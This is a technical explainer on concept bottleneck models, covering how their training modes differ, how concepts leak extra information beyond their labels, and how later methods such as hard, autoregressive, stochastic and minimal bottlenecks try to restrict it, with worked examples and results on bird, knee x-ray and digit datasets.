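# Learning Faithful Concepts in Concept Bottleneck Models

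## How a concept bottleneck model works and what makes a concept faithful

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of concepts that people can name, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. An ordinary image classifier computes its answer from pixels through thousands of intermediate numbers with no assigned meaning. A concept bottleneck lets a user see what the model detected, and also correct any mistakes and see how the answer changes. Both uses depend on the concepts being faithful, which means that the number labeled "black wing" has to represent a black wing.

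Researchers built models of this kind to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before they were called concept bottleneck models. Networks that skipped the concepts soon became more accurate, so using named concepts seemed to mean giving up accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and most later work starts from their version.

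### The two parts and the two original tasks

Each training example for a concept bottleneck model has an input x, concept labels c and a correct answer y. The concept encoder g maps x to k concept values, one per concept, and the label predictor f maps those values to an answer. The whole model is f(g(x)), so f never receives x directly. Koh and colleagues built such a model by taking an existing network, resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept label. The model needs concept labels only during training.

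Koh and colleagues' bird task uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker, not a birding expert, marked 312 attributes as present or absent. The marks were noisy because workers disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or rufous. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are marked as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing", even one whose wings are not visible in the photograph. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 attributes in 28 groups, such as wing colour.

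The knee task uses 36,369 x-rays of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of how severe the arthritis is, here on four levels from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten ordinal grades for features such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space at a particular spot. Radiologists assigned them image by image, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels, unlike two birds of the same species in CUB. The labels are imperfect because a single radiologist read most of the concepts and because, for patients who never reached the usual threshold for arthritis, most of the values are zeros that nobody read off an x-ray.

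### Three ways to train

Let L_Y be the penalty for a wrong answer and L_C the penalty for wrong concepts, with sums running over the training examples. Independent training fits the two parts separately, f on the true concept labels:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the concepts that g predicts:

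f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint training fits both at once:

f and g minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to task errors. As λ grows, training gives priority to the concept labels, and in the limit it becomes sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units are named after concepts but not trained to match them. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

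Independent training fits f to perfect concept labels, but f then receives imperfect predictions. Joint training lets the answer change the concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as the compromise, because f learns from the kind of input it will later receive and the answer has no influence on g. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) argue instead that sequential training combines the drawbacks of the other two. The original figures, given below, lend little support to that view, because the sequential model did as well as the joint one on the knee x-rays.

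### One bird through the model

Suppose a photograph shows an American crow in strong sunlight, and that only two species and two concepts matter. In this invented example, the concept encoder produces a raw score, or logit, of −0.4 for "black wing" and 0.85 for "brown wing". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns these into probabilities of 0.40 and 0.70. The label predictor multiplies the "black wing" probability by 3 to score the crow, and the "brown wing" probability by 3 to score the brown thrasher. The crow scores 1.2 and the thrasher 2.1. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, giving a 71% chance of a thrasher.

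The probabilities 0.40 and 0.70 are soft concepts. A model with hard concepts would round them to 0 and 1 before passing them to f. f would then give the thrasher a probability of 95%, because rounding removes the uncertainty about the wing.

Now a user checks the list of concepts, sees that the wing is black, and sets "black wing" to 1 and "brown wing" to 0. The scores become 3 and 0, and the model answers "crow" with 95% probability. This step, called an intervention, changes neither the image nor the network's weights, and it does not imply that the concept causes the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may not cause arthritis. If the two occur together, correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade. A user can also intervene before the model makes a mistake, as when a radiologist tells it at the outset that the x-ray shows bone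 spurs.

In practice, a corrected concept can't always be set to exactly 1 or 0. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models give f the concept logits, and no finite logit corresponds to either probability. They instead set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits if it is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They also correct all the wing colours together, because a person who sees the wing can give all of its colours. Connecting f to the probabilities made corrections work better but raised the joint model's task error from 0.199 to 0.224. Many later models represent each concept with a short vector, called an embedding, instead of a single number, and add a scoring function that converts the vector into a probability for the user to read. An intervention in these models has to replace one vector with another.

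### How accurate the first models were

| Training | CUB task error | CUB concept error | OAI task error (RMSE) | OAI concept error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The CUB columns give the share of species and concept predictions that were wrong. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error, on the 0-to-3 scale for the arthritis grade and in standard deviations for the knee concepts. An ordinary network outputs no concepts, so for that row Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict concepts from its internal activations.

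On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss. These were good results for a design with a reputation for inaccuracy. The paper also reported that correcting concepts could substantially reduce the error.

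The concept error of about 3% is harder to interpret because absent labels outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score, which accounts for this imbalance, was a respectable 0.92. The labels themselves are a larger problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the crowdworkers' original marks and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the marks the workers were certain about raised this to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, a worker had marked the concept as present but the species-level vote removed it, which can happen when males and females differ in plumage. In the rest, the label lists a concept as present that the worker did not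 mark, often because that part of the bird was hidden.

A model that reported exactly what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels. To score much higher, a model has to recognise the species and predict its typical attributes, and one that did this perfectly would reach 100% concept accuracy without using the wing or the beak. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model on species-level labels, and it reached 95% concept accuracy and 73% task accuracy. The same design trained on per-image labels reached 80% and 58%. High concept accuracy on CUB is thus weak evidence that the concepts represent what they are named for.

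### Entropy, mutual information and complete concept sets

Much of the later argument is about how much a concept value reveals, and researchers measure this in bits. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, H(Y) is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle the matter. Suppose two of the four species have black wings. Learning whether the wing is black leaves two candidates, and so 1 bit of uncertainty. Mutual information is the reduction:

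I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Add the concept "hooked beak", true of one species in each pair, and the two concepts together supply both bits.

A concept set is complete when it contains all the information in the input that helps predict the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that the image adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known. In the example, the image adds 1 bit when only "black wing" is known and none when both concepts are known.

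The notion of completeness goes back to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which measures how much of a trained network's behaviour a set of concepts can account for. The completeness score is the best accuracy attainable from the concepts minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the full network's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. The paper also shows why testing concepts one at a time cannot measure completeness. If every concept is a fair coin flip and the answer is whether the number of heads is odd, all the concepts together determine the answer. With any one concept missing, the rest predict the answer no better than guessing, so the score falls from 1 to 0.

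Whether CUB is complete depends on whether its concepts are labelled per species or per image. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the 112 concepts as complete by construction, because the majority vote gives each species a unique concept profile. Saralajew and colleagues count CUB as incomplete. They trained classifiers on the true per-image concepts alone, and the best of them identified the right species 37.5% of the time. On Yeh and colleagues' scale, with the ordinary network's 82.5% as the full model's accuracy, that is a completeness of about 0.45. The figure is rough because the per-image labels are noisy and record each concept only as present or absent. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are the normal case outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

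### Four things "faithful" can mean

Moreau and colleagues start from a general definition of faithfulness as "how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For concept bottleneck models, the word covers at least four properties, and a model can have one without another.

In one sense, a concept is faithful if it carries only its stated meaning. In the four-species example, the label "black wing" gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the model's soft value for that concept gives 1.5 bits, the extra half bit is leakage, which is information beyond what the concept's name describes. Moreau and colleagues ask for both accurate detection of the concept and no leakage.

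A concept can also be faithful in the sense that it is distinct from the other concepts. The value for "black wing" should not also encode "black tail". The two predictions can still be related, since many birds with black wings have black tails, but they should be exactly as closely related as the true labels are. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version, in which each learned concept must equal a single true concept up to a reversible recoding, such as swapping yes and no.

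Faithfulness also depends on which part of the image the model uses to predict a concept. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows an earlier model that correctly reports a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but maps of what drove the two predictions peak on the lamp's stem and on the background. Concept labels record that a property is present, but not where. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) points out that nothing else in ordinary training ties a concept to a region of the image. A user who inspects the beak and corrects "curved beak" may therefore be changing a value that was based on the plumage.

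The last property is that the label predictor should use the concepts as an expert would. Espinosa Zarlenga tests for this by supplying the true concepts and checking whether the model gives the answer an expert would. Bortolotti and colleagues show that a model can fail badly at this even when its answers are correct. Their model sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. It is trained only on the answers, without concept labels, and no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then learn to represent each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, and to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, even though the model has learned neither the digits nor addition. Given an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1 instead of 1. Concept labels make such failures less likely but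 do not rule them all out, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem.

The species-level labels of CUB show that a concept can have one of these properties without another. If the hard value for "hooked beak" always equals its label, it carries no information beyond the label, but the model may have predicted it from the feathers. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which concerns concept layers added to an already trained network, defines faithfulness by the concept encoder alone. It reports an unfaithful encoder for which a leakage measure is zero, and a faithful one whose label predictor still uses leaked information.

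Researchers disagree about which of these properties a useful model needs. Moreau and colleagues treat surplus information as a flaw that training should remove, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some of it to be accurate. Researchers also disagree about how to achieve these properties. Some add penalties to the training loss, some change the architecture, and others, like Yan and colleagues, use labels that mark where in the image each concept appears.

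## How concepts come to carry extra information

Two short papers from 2021 started the argument over surplus information, and most later methods respond to them. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) shrank the bottleneck of the knee x-ray model to a single unit. They trained a separate model for each of the ten x-ray concepts and kept the weight λ = 1 that Koh and colleagues had chosen. For comparison, they built a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives only the true value of that concept.

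| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true values) | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors on the arthritis grade, averaged over five training runs, and each range covers the ten concepts.

The joint results show that the single unit held more than its concept. A prediction of a concept can at best equal the true value, so a label predictor that works from the prediction should do no better than the oracle, yet the joint model did better for all ten concepts. Its performance also fell little when nine of the ten concepts were removed. The true value of the tenth concept is among the least useful (an oracle error of 0.80), but the joint model trained on that concept had the lowest error of all, 0.44, which is about what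 Koh and colleagues' ordinary network achieved with no bottleneck. The unit labeled as a concept had become an estimate of the arthritis grade, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that "there is no concept bottleneck".

The comparison can reveal leakage only when the true concepts predict the answer poorly. All ten true values together give an error of 0.16, far below that of any of the trained models, which make mistakes when they predict concepts from an x-ray. A joint model with all ten concepts could leak just as much and still have a higher error than the oracle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) later used this comparison to define leakage as the task accuracy a model gains over the best predictor that uses true concepts, a definition that would also give zero here.

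Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle, and suggested that perhaps only independent training works as intended. Their results give some reason to doubt the sequential model. Its error is lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and equal for the tenth. They also compared how much each concept contributed to the answer on the bird task. The sequential model's contributions agreed only moderately with the oracle's (an R² of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the joint model's agreed less (0.24).

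### How one number can separate two species

Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the concept "black wing" is labeled "present" for both and can't help tell them apart. Suppose the concept encoder outputs 0.7 for photographs of crows and 0.9 for photographs of ravens. Both values are above 0.5, so the usual accuracy measure counts every prediction as correct.

The label predictor can still separate the species by the gap. For example, it could compute the score 40 × (p − 0.8), where p is the predicted value, and use the sigmoid to turn the score into the probability of a raven. A raven photograph scores 4, for a probability of 98%, and a crow photograph scores −4, for a probability of 2%. If the two species are equally common, the true label provides 0 bits of information about the species, while the soft value provides the full bit. Rounding would turn both values into 1, so the label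 predictor could no longer tell the species apart. The gap can also cause a wrong prediction when a user confirms a concept. If someone looks at a crow, agrees that the wing is black and sets the value to 1, the score rises to 8 and the model predicts "raven" with near certainty.

Joint training produces such gaps because they reduce the total penalty. Suppose the encoder started with 0.9 for both species. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln p, so lowering the crow's value to 0.7 raises the concept penalty on each crow photograph from 0.11 to 0.36. The task penalty for guessing between two species is ln 2, or 0.69, and the gap reduces it to 0.02 on every photograph of either bird. With Koh and colleagues' bird setting of λ = 0.01, the extra concept penalty adds only 0.0025 to the total. Even at λ = 1, the gap would lower the total penalty. *Addressing Leakage in Concept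 Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same trade-off with two concepts. An encoder can rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs, although both animals have fur and a tail.

Nothing in the training objective prevents a concept unit from carrying extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept penalty requires each unit to hold all the information about its concept but doesn't stop it from holding more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

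### Leakage without joint training

If leakage occurred only because the encoder was trained to help predict the task label, sequential training would prevent it, because the encoder is finished before anyone specifies a task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to predict whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concept labels were therefore "no" for every image, so a predictor that used only those labels could do no better than 50% accuracy.

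Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept encoder on these labels, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on the encoder's output probabilities. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

Others have found similar results. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) got 67.3% accuracy with soft concepts and 50.5% when they rounded the same concepts to yes or no. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) instead trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s and tested on all the other digits. They still got about 64% accuracy, even with a simple linear label predictor. They also argue that more concept labels would not help. If the labelled concepts are statistically related to things nobody labelled, an encoder that captures the concepts better also reveals more about those things.

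A concept encoder in effect draws a boundary between inputs that have the concept and inputs that don't, and the probability it outputs depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points on a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters. The task label is "yes" for the clusters at −1 and 2 and "no" for the others, so half the points on each side of the boundary are "yes" and the concept label doesn't help predict the task label. If the boundary is the horizontal line at height zero and the logit is the height itself, the four clusters receive probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a label predictor only has to learn to answer "yes" near 0.27 and 0.88. In their experiment, soft concepts gave 85.6% accuracy on this problem and hard concepts gave 49.5%.

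They also built a version in which no point has the concept, which matches the digit test more closely. The encoder learns to predict "no" for every point by placing its boundary beyond all the data. The points still lie at different distances from the boundary, and a label predictor using the soft values was right 98.1% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues found signs of this in the digits. They computed the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images differ most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the value for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the value for "is a 5". The two concept values therefore carried rough information about that position, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

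How much extra information the concepts carry depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts themselves. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each point had two features and exactly one of three concepts. Predicting the answer from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, while a network that used the features directly reached 99.3%. A sequential model reached 95.9%, although its encoder identified the right concept only 87% of the time. When the researchers put the encoder's outputs through a sigmoid, which distorts distances more, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Good predictions from a soft concept are therefore poor evidence that the concept matters. A model might predict Parkinson's disease well from its estimated probability of "increased tremors" even if tremors and the disease were barely related in the data.

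### Concepts with no meaning at all

The concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" are arguably related to whether a number is odd or even, so Mahinpei and colleagues also tested made-up concepts. They divided the space of pixel values with random hyperplanes and labelled each image by the side it fell on. They then predicted odd or even for images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, using the random concepts either as hard values or as the soft outputs of a sequential model. The figures are averages over ten runs.

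| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. Accuracy with soft values approaches that figure as the number of concepts grows, and its lead over accuracy with hard values widens from 3 percentage points to 14. The hard column also suggests that rounding doesn't solve the problem, because enough arbitrary yes-or-no answers identify an image fairly well. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, since a correct yes-or-no value holds nothing beyond its label, but it means you can't tell from task accuracy alone whether a set of concepts is meaningful.

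The finding carries over to newer models that have no concept labels and instead use CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used 64 random dictionary phrases as concepts and reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With 60 concepts, random phrases gave 89.2% and phrases chosen for the task gave about 91%. CLIP describes each image with 512 numbers, and each phrase's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so a large enough set of phrases recovers most of the description regardless of what the phrases mean. Meaning mattered more on the bird photographs, where random phrases gave 52% and phrases chosen for the task gave 65%.

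Random concepts have since become a test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Shuffling preserves how often concepts occur together but removes their connection to the images, so any accuracy above chance can't come from the concepts. A "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly in the paper's tests because its label predictor takes continuous concept values as input.

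### When a concept is missing

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when the concept set leaves out something the task needs. They drew three independent random numbers, here called u, v and w, and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are. They trained a joint model with units for u and v only.

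The true labels for u and v determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends on w, and a predictor can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%, not the roughly 83% that the paper gives. Mahinpei and colleagues mostly report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counted as half. The labels for u and v disagree in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of all pairs are ties. The best possible AUC is therefore 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, which a network trained on the true labels achieved.

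The joint model achieved 0.999, so its two units had to be carrying information about w. Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed this with a purity test, which used each unit's output to predict each of the three concepts. Because the three numbers are independent, a pure unit should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. The units for u and v scored 0.97 and 0.98 on their own concepts and about 0.75 on w, for which the model had no labels and no unit. Raising λ above 0.1 held the units closer to their labels but lowered task accuracy.

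One remedy is to add a third, unlabeled unit to capture the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this and report that it failed. The spare unit predicted w with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, and in some runs it also carried information about u and v. The wide spread allows a more favorable reading. Because the spare unit has no label, it may be high when w is negative, and an AUC near 0 is then as informative as one near 1. If the ± is a standard deviation, the unit must have tracked w closely in many runs, but sometimes in reverse. The other two units still predicted w with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the spare unit clearly did not rid them of that information. The paper also tried forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated, which did not stop leakage either.

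### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Later work distinguishes two kinds of extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines task leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and inter-concept leakage as how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

The one-concept x-ray models can show only task leakage, since they have no second concept. The crow and raven example is also task leakage. Inter-concept leakage appears in the toy problem, where the unit for u predicts whether v is positive with an AUC of about 0.65, although u and v are unrelated in the data. The two kinds can overlap. Since v helps decide the answer, a unit for u that carries information about v also carries more information about the answer than it should. Espinosa Zarlenga says that an unlabelled spare unit may carry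 both kinds of leakage.

A concept unit can carry information about other concepts even when the bottleneck includes every concept needed to predict the label. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave the toy model labelled units for all three concepts, each unit predicted its own concept almost perfectly, but also predicted the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. This mixing makes it harder to tell which concept an answer depends on. The three concepts count equally in the true rule, but in label predictors trained on the mixed values, u appeared to matter more than it does.

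## The view that a concept should carry only what its label says

Many researchers concluded from these findings that a concept value should hold only the information in its label. Havasi and colleagues argue for this by considering a person who supervises the model. In their example of cats and dogs, that person can't know whether a high value for "fur" describes the animal or is a code for "cat". Explaining the model's answer would take detailed knowledge of how this encoder behaves, which the concepts were supposed to make unnecessary. Corrections also become unreliable, as in the crow example above.

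Moreau and colleagues show a real case in their model, which sorts news articles, each with a photograph, into sport, technology, music and food. Early in training, the value for "athletic performance" was high for sports articles, as it should be. But it also differed clearly between technology, music and food articles, although none of these has more to do with athletics than the others. Part of the value therefore recorded the article's topic, which a reader couldn't tell from the label.

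### Training the label predictor on true labels

Independent training, which trains f on the true concept labels, is the simplest remedy. In those labels, "black wing" is 1 for every crow and raven, so f cannot learn that 0.7 stands for a crow and 0.9 for a raven.

The extra information is still there, though, because the encoder is the same one that sequential training produces, and the digit experiments showed that such encoders leak. Independent training only keeps f from learning to use the leaked information.

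Restricting concepts to what their labels say lowers accuracy. When Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird task, the independent model with soft concepts identified 72.8% of the birds, while a joint model with λ = 0.1 identified 82.7%. Moreau and colleagues found a small loss on news articles (97.3%, against 98.5% for a network without a bottleneck) and a large one on 15 of the CUB species (66.2% against 91.3%). But the independent news model leaked little. Its concepts held extra information equal to 2.7% of the answer's entropy on average, compared with about 38% for two jointly trained competitors. Koh and colleagues had also found that corrections helped independent models more than other models.

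### Hard concepts predicted one after another

Havasi and colleagues go further and let f receive only zeros and ones. Their model doesn't simply round the probabilities. It treats them as the chances of different yes-or-no lists, makes a prediction for each list, and averages:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c)

The sum runs over every possible list c. With 112 concepts there are far too many, so the model draws 200 lists at random.

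Averaging preserves little of the difference between crows and ravens. "Black wing" is "yes" in 70% of the lists for a crow and 90% of those for a raven. Even if f predicted "raven" for every "yes" and "crow" for every "no", the crow photograph would get a 70% probability of being a raven. With soft values, f could lower that probability to 2%. Because f learns from true labels here, nothing in its training favors the rule that "yes" means "raven" and "no" means "crow".

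Hard models were less accurate than soft ones, and Havasi and colleagues attribute the difference to two causes. One is that the concept set may leave out something the task needs. They measure this with a completeness score, I(C; Y) / I(C, X; Y), which is 1 when the image X adds no information about the task label Y beyond what the concepts C provide. To carry the missing information outside the named concepts, they add a side channel of unlabelled binary units.

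They also blame an encoder that predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. If the two are drawn separately, a quarter of the lists will include both and another quarter will include neither. Unlike a hard model, a soft model can learn that two values near 0.5 mean "one or the other".

The solution is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the values it has already drawn:

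p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_(k−1))

A small network for each concept takes the image features and the earlier concept values as input. Once the model has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to nearly zero. Corrections take an extra step because a user may correct a concept late in the order. The model inserts the corrected value into every list, then weights each list by the probability it had assigned to that value given the earlier values in that list. If the user says that scales are present, lists that already contain fur get almost no weight, so the earlier predictions also change.

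Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "mild fever", which adds 1 point, and "severe hypotension", which adds 3.

| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
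| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The concept columns count an example as correct only if the model predicts all its concepts correctly. The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly, yet it got the species right 82% of the time. The autoregressive model was within a percentage point of the best soft model on the birds and slightly better on the hospital records.

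The bird result is weaker than it looks. The hard models had a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones a linear one, which may explain part of the difference. The species-level labels are a bigger problem. Getting all 112 of them right is almost the same as identifying the species, and the autoregressive model's figures for the two are nearly equal. An encoder that uses its earlier predictions as input can infer the species and predict the remaining labels from it. The hospital concepts don't have this problem, and there the autoregressive encoder gained only about two points over the plain hard model. It also took more than six times as long to train per pass through the data.

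### Concepts that change together

Later models capture the dependence between hard concepts without a fixed order. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), the encoder predicts a normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair. The model draws logits from this distribution, turns them into yes-or-no values and passes those to f.

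When a user corrects one concept, the others move according to their covariance with it:

new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance) × shift in the corrected logit

Suppose the logit for "yellow primary colour" is −0.5 and the logit for "yellow crown" is −0.2, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A user confirms the yellow primary colour, which raises its logit by 2, to 1.5. The crown's logit then rises by 1.6, to 1.4, and its probability goes from about 0.45 to 0.80, even though the user hasn't said anything about the crown.

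Too large a shift would override what the encoder detected in the image, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the logit that best fits the user's answer within a 99% confidence region around the original prediction. They train both parts of the model jointly, using a differentiable approximation to the random draws. Joint training lets the final answer influence the encoder again, but the encoder can pass on extra information only by changing how often a concept comes out as "yes".

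The model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a plain hard model and 69.2% for the autoregressive one, which took 15 times as long to predict. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that the update is only approximate, because it depends on the single logit chosen to represent the user's "yes". If the encoder was very unsure about the corrected concept, the shift can be large enough to push other concepts the wrong way.

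The paper's alternative is a set of typical concept profiles, which the model learns without labels. Within a profile the concepts are independent, and the image determines each profile's weight. Suppose a photograph of a face gives equal weight to a "dressed-up" profile, in which earrings and a necklace each have a probability of 0.75, and a "casual" one, in which each has a probability of 0.25. If a user confirms the earrings, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the dressed-up profile to 0.75, and the probability of a necklace rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The calculation is exact and doesn't require choosing a logit.

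This model identified 72.4% of the birds in CUB, against 69.9% for the stochastic model and 67.3% for a plain hard one in the same experiments. Its lead over the plain hard model was smaller on the CIFAR photographs, at two to three points. One would expect a larger gain on CUB, where each species has a single fixed profile. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance to unlabelled variables, so that correcting a concept updates those too.

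### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Hard concepts restrict what reaches the label predictor, but the numbers underneath can still hold anything. Almudévar and colleagues restrict the numbers themselves. Let z_j be the encoder's representation of concept j. It is sufficient if it holds all the information about the label c_j that the encoder can extract. It is minimal if it holds nothing else about the image, which means that

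I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

On this view, a concept's representation should reveal nothing about the picture beyond the concept's label. The ordinary concept penalty trains the representation to predict the label but doesn't remove other information, which is why Almudévar and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for everything beyond the label. The encoder outputs a value g_j(x) and adds random noise with a variance of 1 to produce z_j. For a yes-or-no concept, the label sets a target t(c_j), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the distribution of z_j given the image with a normal distribution centred on the target. As both have a variance of 1, it reduces to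 a squared distance:

D_j = ½ (g_j(x) − t(c_j))²

If this is zero for every image, all images with the same label produce the same distribution of z_j, and the representation can't tell them apart. This is an information bottleneck, a general method for compressing a representation until it keeps only what is relevant to a chosen variable. The full training objective is to minimise

Σ [ −log q(y | z) − β Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) + γ Σ_j D_j ]

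over the training examples. Here q(y | z) is the probability that the model gives the right answer, and q(c_j | z_j) is the probability it gives the right concept label. The weight β sets the importance of accurate concepts, and γ sets the strictness of the bottleneck.

Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the target for both is 3. If the encoder outputs 2 for crows and 4 for ravens, f can partly separate them despite the noise, and the task penalty falls from 0.69 to about 0.36 on average. The gap also adds a penalty of 0.5γ for each photograph. With γ = 1, this exceeds the reduction in the task penalty, so training closes the gap. With γ = 0.1, the gap still lowers the total penalty. The noise is essential because without it f could separate the two species using any gap, however small.

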